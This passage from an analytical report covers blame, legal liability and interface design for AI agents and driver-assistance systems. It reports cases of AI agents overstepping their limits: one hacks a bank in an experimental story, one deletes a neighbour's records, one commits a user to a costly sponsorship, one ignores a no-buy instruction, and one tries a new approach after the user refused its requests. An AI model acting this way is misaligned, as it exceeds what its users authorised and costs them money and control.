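| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |

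The first row shows the results of repeating the original story with new participants. When one side made an innocent request and the other chose to hack, participants mostly blamed whoever chose the hacking. But they blamed a human who made that choice more than an AI (94 compared with 74). This fits Avery's suggestion that people hold machines to a lower moral standard. That explanation has limits, because participants still blamed the AI more than a user who had asked for something harmless.

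How much people blamed the user also depended on how the researchers described the technology. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. People gave the user 28 points of blame in this version and 50 when the AI was a single system, although the user made the same harmless request in both.

Mentioning the developer had a similar effect. In one story, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants blamed the user less than in the original story, even though leaving the AI unsupervised was another reason to blame the user. They blamed the AI about as much as before. A shopper whose agent relies on a model company, a payment service and a shop might also feel that little of the blame is theirs. However, hacking a bank is much more serious and surprising than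 buying the wrong ink, so the figures may not apply to everyday purchases.

### Where the machine's blame goes

Participants in these experiments could blame the AI, but a court can't make an AI pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues examined what people do with the AI's share of the blame when they learn this. They taught 199 Americans three simplified legal tests of fault, then asked them to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website on a server he shared with a neighbour. The AI deleted the neighbour's business records without asking, which cost the neighbour $100,000.

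The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Only 36% assigned any fault to the AI in even one case. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI far more readily, perhaps because they had not first learned legal tests and were not asked specifically about legal fault.

Nguyen and colleagues then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked for a new division. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors moved some of its share to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it to the company. This figure includes jurors who only removed the AI and kept the other shares in the same proportions. For example, a juror might first give 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same proportions become about 12%, 47% and 41%, so the user's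 share rises even though the juror hasn't become harsher towards the user. After allowing for this effect, the user or victim gained extra blame in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

These results only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because in most cases neither the user nor the victim took more than a proportional share of the AI's blame. Some of the extra blame went to the victim, who was not operating anything. In the bank-hacking story, the user was the nearest human but received less blame than the AI.

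The driving experiments are a better fit, probably because a driver has an obvious duty to supervise. A driver who misses a hazard has failed at an assigned task, while someone who asks an AI for money has made an innocent request. If this explains the difference, people blame the nearest human only if that person also seems to have had a job to do. They might then blame a shopper who pressed "approve" without reading the order more than one whose agent ordered without requiring approval. None of these experiments tested this.

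### Blame and payment

A person's share of the blame does not reliably show how much they will have to pay. In August 2025, a Florida jury ruled on a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. According to Fortune (2025), the driver had admitted he was wrong to be distracted by his phone and had settled separately with the victims. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

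Tesla nevertheless had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The compensation was roughly a third of the total loss of about $130 million, but the punitive damages brought Tesla's bill to almost twice that loss. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn or reduce the award, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

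Some rules also make the amount owed jump when someone's share of the blame changes slightly. Suppose a jury finds the user of an AI agent 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss and the company that deployed it 90% at fault. Under proportionate liability, the user owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from either the user or the company. The victim's share can matter just as much, because some states refuse compensation to victims with any fault and others refuse it to victims who are at least 50% at fault.

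Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such rules change how jurors divide the blame. Jurors who had learned a rule with a threshold moved a party's share across it in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only proportional rules. One juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before, which allowed the victim to recover damages. The rules made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, but the margin of error around that estimate almost included zero. People therefore seem to decide blame mostly without regard to the payment, so a user can't infer from an accurate sense of blame how much money is at risk.

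People also distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Where intuition and the law differ

The table compares people's intuitions about blame with the legal position in five cases. The intuitions about shopping and business agents are extrapolated from the bank-hacking experiments.

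| Case | Whom people would probably blame | Legal position | Likely mistake by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders an AI to hack a bank | Mainly the user | The user is liable | Little or none |
| Driver and driver assistance both miss a hazard | The driver, but also the car | The driver remains fully responsible for the driving, though the manufacturer may owe some damages | Underestimates responsibility if they rely on the car's share |
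| British self-driving car crashes during a transition demand | Mainly the driver | Once the rules are in force, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the driving | Overestimates responsibility |
| US shopper's agent ignores an instruction not to buy and pays by debit card | Mainly the agent | The bank probably owes no refund, and a claim against the provider is uncertain | Underestimates responsibility |
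| British firm's agent breaks consumer law without the firm's knowledge | Mainly the agent | The firm is responsible | Underestimates responsibility |

A driver can also overestimate their responsibility just after a handover. The British Act's standard of careful and competent driving could excuse someone who had almost no time to react, but Avery's participants mostly blamed the driver even then.

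People probably underestimate a user's responsibility for an AI agent's actions more often than they overestimate it. The user in the bank-hacking story may well have committed no crime, since they neither intended the hacking nor knew about it, so assigning them little blame can be consistent with criminal law. But blame is a less reliable guide to who has to pay for a purchase, as the debit card case shows.

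The law may move closer to these intuitions in some places. Nguyen and colleagues explain that new European rules make producers liable for defective AI products released from 9 December 2026, even without proof of negligence. That could help people harmed by a defective agent, but it doesn't require the producer to refund every unwanted purchase.

All these predictions assume that people judge themselves as they judge strangers. Participants read short stories with clear facts and knew that harm had occurred, but a user must decide how carefully to supervise a system before anything goes wrong. Self-interest could make users more lenient towards themselves, as it seemed to in the traffic-light game, where many people treated yellow as permission to go.

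The little evidence on how users see their own responsibility is consistent with the table. Most drivers in the Volvo study felt responsible in both modes, but few shoppers in Riskified's survey thought the shopper should be held responsible for an AI's bad purchases. Neither study compared people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of others, so the size of any difference is unknown.

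## Design choices that show users where their responsibility lies

Users will often be wrong about their legal responsibility if they judge it by who seems to deserve the blame. Designers can give them better information, and legislators can write rules that require users to know less. To act on the limits of their responsibility, users have to know the rule, know which mode is on and have time to respond. Most design choices help with only one or two of these.

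### Feature names

A feature's name can help drivers work out which rule applies to it, since many will learn little else about the feature before switching it on. In a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, interviewers gave each person two of five names for driver assistance systems, without the car brands, and asked what was safe to do while the system was on. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports that drivers were most likely to consider each activity in the survey safe when the system was called "Autopilot". IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), a news release from the insurers' research institute, adds that 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, compared with no more than 33% for any other name.

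One of those other names was Super Cruise, the only system of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The names therefore tended to mislead people about which system allowed hands-free driving. Many drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot in the news, so its reputation may explain some of the result.

A carmaker can also reuse a brand name for a system that gives the driver different legal responsibilities. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz used "Drive Pilot" for a Level 2 system, but in 2025 Ipsos used the name in its survey as an example of a self-driving feature. A driver who learned the name from the older car would keep watching the road unnecessarily in the newer one.

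Descriptive names seem to work better. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) tested them on 37 employees of a German federal transport research institute, none from its automotive engineering division. All read a plain explanation of the driver's possible roles, then watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw names such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode" and, for most systems, a short reminder such as "You may disengage, remain available for takeover". The other group saw the same icons with names such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

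| Question | Correct with descriptive names and reminders | Correct with marketing-style names |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 73% | 50% |
| Who does the driving? | 68% | 53% |
| How may you behave? | 68% | 51% |
| Which of six activities may you do? | 53% | 44% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, so understanding their role did not reliably help people decide whether they could nap or watch a film. Both groups were about equally certain of their answers, although one was wrong more often. The experiment can't separate the effects of the names and the reminders. The marketing-style names were in English, a foreign language for the participants, though German carmakers often use English names.

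Britain has chosen to restrict misleading names instead of prescribing clear ones. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that ministers made the regulations on 1 July 2026. They take effect on 7 January 2027. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the eight terms that businesses may no longer use to promote a car that lacks official approval as self-driving:

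- "automated" and "autonomous", when they describe the whole vehicle
- "automated driving" and "autonomous driving"
- "drive autonomously" and "drive itself"
- "driverless" and "self-driving"

A manufacturer can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because that describes one feature. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, using a restricted term unlawfully can lead to a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

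Adding a qualification does not make a restricted term lawful. CCAV's *Automated vehicles* (2025), the government's consultation on the terms, gives the example of a company that would commit an offence by calling an unapproved car "self-driving", even if it added that the car operates "under human supervision". Tesla therefore appears unable to use the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in British marketing unless the car gains approval. The Ipsos survey supports this strict approach, since adding "Supervised" barely changed people's beliefs about legal responsibility.

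"Autopilot" is not on the list, although it is the name with the most evidence against it. CCAV expected to deal with brand names under a broader offence in the Act, which covers marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unapproved car can drive itself. That standard is vaguer than the clear rule manufacturers face for "self-driving".

The restrictions require some rebranding, but they mostly enforce a meaning the industry already accepts. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents broad agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" is correct only for a system whose user need not pay attention. The restrictions remove misleading terms but do not tell drivers what a system requires of them. A driver who doesn't know what BlueCruise is will not learn it from the absence of the word "autonomous". The restricted words may become more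 useful once approved cars are on sale, because a buyer who sees "self-driving" in an advertisement will then have good reason to take it literally. The Act also allows ministers to protect a symbol in the same way, but they have not yet chosen one.

### Training and balanced information

Training teaches drivers the rule and can also teach them to read the display. Its effect depends on what it emphasises, even when every statement in it is true. AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half received training on "AutonoDrive" that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half received training on "DriveAssist" that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise, and neither version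 of the training omitted important safety information.

The AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although all the training materials said it could not. They were also more willing to talk on a phone. Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a motorway-type road with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly switched off, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond.

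Many of the differences in understanding persisted after the drive, and some grew. An uneventful drive gives people little reason to revise their beliefs about what the car would do in an emergency, so the first explanation they get is particularly important, whether it comes from a dealer, an advertisement or a friend. The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also measured beliefs about the car's abilities, not about legal responsibility.

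Information helps only the people who receive it. CCAV cites research in which drivers felt they clearly understood the Highway Code's passages on automated vehicles when they read them in detail, but said they don't usually consult the Code in daily life. Pattinson, Chen and Basu (2020), in *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, favour special training, possibly followed by a certificate or licence, for people who share the driving with a car. A licence requirement would also reach people who borrow a car or buy one second-hand. But every driver would have to spend time and money on it, and a general course can't easily cover the different controls of each make. Manufacturers could train their own customers, but they would need a reason to emphasise their products' limits.

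Road safety campaigns can have the opposite problem and emphasise misuse too much. In *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, Shi warns that headlines about how many drivers treat driver assistance as self-driving may make this seem normal. Shi recommends that campaigns instead describe what drivers should do. The argument relies on research into social norms, not on trials of driving campaigns, but it is consistent with the traffic-light game, in which seeing one player break the rule led others to break it too.

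### Warnings and consent screens

A car could display its legal conditions before each journey and keep a self-driving feature off until the driver presses "I agree". In principle, the driver would then learn the conditions just before needing them. The manufacturer would also have evidence that the driver had accepted the duty to take over and the risk of doing so.

Pattinson and colleagues doubt that asking drivers to accept an on-screen notice would work. Drivers see the notice only after they have bought or hired the car and got in, so they are inclined to accept whatever lets them leave. They have seen many similar notices and tend to assume this one contains the same terms. A proper explanation of the risks would be long, and a short one would leave out things the driver needs to know. Drivers would also find it hard to weigh losing a legal right after some future crash against the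 convenience of using the feature now.

These reasons come mainly from research on websites and privacy notices. Drivers might pay more attention to a warning about prosecution or losing their licence, and Pattinson and colleagues note that this needs more research. But physical danger alone does not guarantee attention. During a Southwest Airlines flight's emergency landing in 2018, many passengers could not quickly find their oxygen masks or use them properly, although the crew had given the usual safety demonstration.

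The agreement might also fail in court. English law can prevent people from suing over a risk they voluntarily accepted, but only if they understood it. A driver could argue that they did not absorb the warning, and that the manufacturer knew drivers rarely do. If that argument succeeded, the screen would have neither guided the driver nor settled who pays. Pattinson and colleagues do not consider defective cars, since a manufacturer can't use this kind of consent to escape liability for a defect.

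The reminders in the German experiment avoided some of these problems. They were only a few words long, appeared when a system switched on and did not require the driver to give anything up. More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them when answering. But participants saw each reminder only once, in a test about driving roles, and a driver who sees the same sentence every day may stop reading it.

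### Displays, handover demands and attention monitoring

A display can correct a driver's mistaken belief about the mode while the car is moving, which training can't do. It has to be noticeable and easy to interpret. In another study described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz. A small steering-wheel icon was green while the car was centring itself in its lane and grey when it had stopped.

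Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane-centring was inactive. Many of those given a brief introduction to the icons could tell, but they often couldn't explain why the function had stopped. With or without training, most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect.

These volunteers only had to watch and answer questions, so drivers on a real road might do worse. The driver of that Mercedes was legally responsible whatever the colour of the icon. If a car used an equally small icon to show a change in legal responsibility, the change would be very hard to see. Sounds are more noticeable, but IIHS notes that drivers often find them annoying.

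People understand explicit demands much better. In the German experiment, everyone who saw the message "Please drive yourself!" understood it, and so did 17 of the 18 people who saw the version without text. This is consistent with the survey by Kim and colleagues.

A timed handover demand also gives the driver time to prepare. The United Nations regulation sets a minimum of ten seconds, which may be too short for some people. Pattinson and colleagues cite studies in which drivers needed 8 to 40 seconds to regain their awareness of the road. Drivers may put their hands on the wheel and believe they are ready long before then. A longer period would help them, but the car would have to recognise problems further ahead or stop safely on its own.

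Attention monitoring can keep drivers watching the road even if they don't know the law. Mueller and colleagues surveyed roughly 600 regular users, and most said they found safeguards such as attention reminders and lockouts helpful and felt safer with them. Some found the safeguards annoying and tried to get around them, and these drivers may need them most.

Monitoring could also help drivers recognise which mode the car is in. If a car warned drivers whenever they looked away under driver assistance, but checked only that they were awake while it was self-driving, they would soon notice the difference and might learn the boundary between the modes without reading a manual. But if the camera fails, or a driver fools it, the driver may take the lack of warnings as permission to look away.

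### Approving an agent's actions

Many people want an AI agent to do the work while they keep the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks such as travel and personal finance, and the written answers often expressed this preference. An agent that asks for approval before each action seems to satisfy it. The prompt warns the user before the agent acts, gives them time to stop it, and marks an apparently clear point at which responsibility changes.

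Permission prompts can show users where their responsibility lies only if users read them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 agent users. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the agent's requests are probably safe.

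In a more revealing test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software company that summarises Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the decline among the human testers fits what happens to people who supervise cars for long periods.

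Prompts can also be impossible to judge, even when users read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the action would do. One such prompt was a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run.

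Habitual approval is particularly bad for users because it can increase their responsibility without increasing their care. If they approve an action without reading it, their approval may still count as authorisation, and under the provider's terms, it may also count as the check they promised to make. A log could show 50 approvals even if the user considered only the first five.

Designers can make agents ask users fewer and better questions. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, and that agents should require extra confirmation for hard-to-reverse actions. An agent could then read files without asking but stop for confirmation before deleting a database.

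A system can also ask the user to approve a whole plan in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give users some of the richest information available, while most permission prompts in current products show only a raw command. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans and infers that they read plans more carefully than prompts. That may be so, but plans may simply need correcting more often than single commands. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans users miss.

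Approving a plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of the agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The user could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had been trying to set.

A limit is more reliable when something other than the agent enforces it. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that lets users write a rule such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form) and blocks actions that would break it. Participants chose permissions of limited scope 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary prompts. The sample was small, and the tasks involved files, commands and messages, not purchases.

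A spending limit would apply the same idea to shopping. If the card issuer refuses any payment that would take the agent's spending above £50 in a month, the user knows the most they can lose on its purchases that month. This makes even partial responsibility easy to understand, because the user has to remember only one number. The user can't be as certain about a limit they only mention to the agent, as in the case of the unwanted shirt. However, a firm limit will sometimes block a purchase the user wants, and users who raise it for one order may forget to lower it again.

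Users may also fail to set tighter limits for riskier actions. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 students, 50 of whom had an AI assistant, to complete 16 tasks on a website. They found no significant relationship between the type of operation and whether students gave it to the assistant, even though some tasks involved deleting users or posts. The students had nothing of their own to lose, so they might be more careful with real data. Still, it would be safer for providers to set strict default limits on deletion and payment than to rely on users to add them.

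### Records and the AI AGENT Act

In the shirt case, no record linked the user's instruction to the charge. A linked record would show what the user asked for, which steps the agent took and what the user approved.

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts could use such a log to find where an agent departed from its instructions. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to a large payment. A log could show whether the agent had ever asked him to approve the sponsorship.

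Yao compares an agent that strays from its task to an employee who leaves assigned work to do something else. The employer may not be liable for what the employee does then. Under this approach, the user would not automatically be liable for everything that followed from their instruction. Yao also wants developers to build agents that check a user's constraints before acting and keep a record that investigators can use.

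A log of an agent's actions helps decide who pays after a loss, but by then it is too late to guide the user. To guide them earlier, the agent can also display the log as it works, or send a short notice after each purchase while they can still cancel. Detailed logs also reduce privacy, since a record of everything an agent did for someone may include their messages and details of their health and finances.

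A bill in the US Senate would require such records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would let people appoint registered agents to act for them on large online platforms. Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes the main duties:

- keep real-time records of the agent's actions and give them to the user
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
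- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- obtain the user's specific consent before passing on any authority

No contract could waive these duties. For example, a provider could not use its terms to let its agent ignore spending instructions. The agent that bought the shirt would clearly have broken the duty to follow directions, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against its provider.

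But the bill does not settle who would pay for the shirt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, it neither divides losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers nor determines when an agent can legally bind its user. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The records might show exactly what happened but not who bears the cost. Warner's office says the FTC would have to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents, but describes these as preventing harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

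In its July analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine reported that the bill was before a Senate committee and would probably change. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Changing the rule to fit what users can see

Legislators can make a user's responsibility depend directly on a signal. A rule for cars might be "You are responsible for the driving unless the blue light is on." Drivers would still have to learn the rule, but they would not need to know the system's internal state. If the light stayed on by mistake, the manufacturer would be responsible, so it would have a strong reason to make the signal reliable. For a shopping agent, the rule might be that users pay only for orders they approved after seeing the price and seller.

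The British Act already lets users keep their immunity after the government suspends a car's authorisation, if they could not reasonably have known of the suspension. A visible signal would extend this protection to other changes of mode.

Manufacturers could exploit such a rule. A car might turn off the light one second before a crash, making the driver responsible when it is too late to act. The rule would therefore need a minimum warning period, and the car would have to record the signal so investigators could check it. Agent providers could similarly add approval screens mainly to move liability to users, who would click through them out of habit.

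Legislators could also reduce the number of ways responsibility can be divided between the person and the system. The German institute's scheme, which Shi describes, replaces the engineering levels with three roles. A person is a driver at Levels 1 and 2, a "user" who must respond to handover demands at Level 3, and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The European car-testing programme Euro NCAP already uses the scheme to inform consumers. The scheme is consistent with research, cited by Czupi and Shi, in which laypeople could mainly distinguish only the extremes of the engineering scale.

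Some people still find three roles hard to understand. All the participants in the German experiment had just read about the scheme, but both groups still understood the Level 4 system fairly poorly. Legislators could reduce the roles to two by approving only self-driving features that never need the person to take over. People would then be either driving or not driving, but they would have to wait longer for any car that could drive itself.

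Some researchers would instead make the boundary more detailed. Pattinson and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bellet and colleagues in which the driver and the car have overlapping tasks that change as the car monitors the driver, gives a warning and hands over control. This describes a handover more accurately than treating it as a simple switch, and it might help a court divide responsibility fairly after a crash. But drivers need a simpler account beforehand, because this one would require them to keep track of several overlapping duties during the few seconds when they are busiest.

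### Making the provider liable by default

The most radical choice is to make the provider pay for a system's mistakes unless one of a few clear exceptions applies. Most users would then not need to know the rules or which mode the system is in to avoid an unexpected bill. American debit card law already treats theft in a similar way.

One objection is that users will take less care if somebody else pays for the losses. The earlier example of checking an agent's orders shows why. Each check takes £2 worth of the user's time. Suppose a wrong order loses £40, and the chance of one is 50% with no checks, 25% with one, 15% with two and 12.5% with three. If the provider pays for every loss, checking takes the user's time and saves them no money, so they make no checks and the expected loss is £20 an order. Two checks would have reduced the combined cost of checking and losses to £10 an order.

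The provider may be able to prevent mistakes more cheaply than the user can. If software costing £1 an order could confirm that a cartridge fits the printer and reduce the expected loss to £5, the total cost would be £6 without any checks by the user. A liable provider would install that software because it would save £14 an order. If users were liable instead, the provider would install it only if users noticed the difference and chose their agent accordingly.

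The objection also depends on liability making users careful. Users who wrongly believe the provider will pay already make few checks, so changing the law to match their belief would not make them much less careful. Drivers have another reason to be careful, because they could be injured in a crash no matter who pays for it. That reason is weaker for drivers who have never seen their system fail, and it does not apply to agent users.

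Legislators can keep some of the incentive by making users pay a small fixed amount, as insurance policies often do. The table shows the user's expected cost in the same example, with the cheapest choice in bold.

| Checks | Provider pays everything | User pays the first £10 | User pays the first £25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **£0** | £5 | £12.50 |
| 1 | £2 | **£4.50** | £8.25 |
| 2 | £4 | £5.50 | **£7.75** |
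| 3 | £6 | £7.25 | £9.13 |

Having to pay the first £10 of any wrong order is enough to make a user check once, and £25 is enough to make them check twice. Most people could also remember this partial responsibility, since one fixed sum is easier to learn than the difference between authorised and unauthorised payments. The rule would influence only users who know about it and have a rough idea of how often the agent makes mistakes.

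Default liability has other drawbacks. Providers would raise prices to recover some of their losses, and they might withdraw useful features or reject honest complaints as fraud. Yao warns that unpredictable liability can discourage developers from innovating. Exceptions for tampering or deliberate misuse would be necessary, but users would have to understand each one. We also don't know how much less careful people would become, and the effect may differ between a system that buys a £30 shirt and one that drives a car at 70 miles per hour.

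### Testing whether users can see the boundary

Designers can test whether a design makes a boundary of responsibility clear by asking the same users about cases on both sides of it. The cases should differ only in the fact that changes the user's responsibility. In a driving simulator, for example, researchers could pause the car at unannounced moments, ask, "If the car hit something now, would you be responsible for how it was driving?" and compare the answers with the car's log. For an AI agent, they could describe two purchases of the same item, one within the limit that determines who pays and one above it.

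Let *H* be the share of people who say they are responsible when they are, and *F* the share who say so when they are not. The difference, *H − F*, measures how well people distinguish the two situations. It is 100 percentage points if everyone answers correctly in both, and zero if the same share say they are responsible in each. The following figures are invented.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
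| Say they are responsible when they are (*H*) | 95% | 80% |
| Say they are responsible when they are not (*F*) | 90% | 20% |
| Difference (*H − F*) | 5 points | 60 points |

A test covering only cases where users are responsible would favour Design A, although its users barely notice the boundary. In the Ipsos survey, the difference between Autopilot and the Automated Lane Keeping System was minus five points.

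The difference alone is not enough to choose a design. With Design B, 20% of people wrongly believe they are not responsible, compared with 5% for Design A, and in a car this is the dangerous mistake. Researchers should therefore report both kinds of error, and a regulator might set a maximum rate for the dangerous one before considering the difference. Researchers should also count "don't know" answers separately, because an unsure driver may look for more information, while a confident one probably won't.

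Czupi and Shi provide a partial model for testing these designs. They asked the same people about systems that leave the user responsible and systems that don't, and compared two designs, so someone who always gave the same answer could not score well. However, their main scores combine all the systems, and their participants watched videos just after reading about the roles. A fuller test would randomly assign people to designs, include the seconds during and after a handover, and repeat the questions some months later. It would also record how quickly people answer, because a driver who takes 15 seconds to realise that they are responsible may already have crashed.
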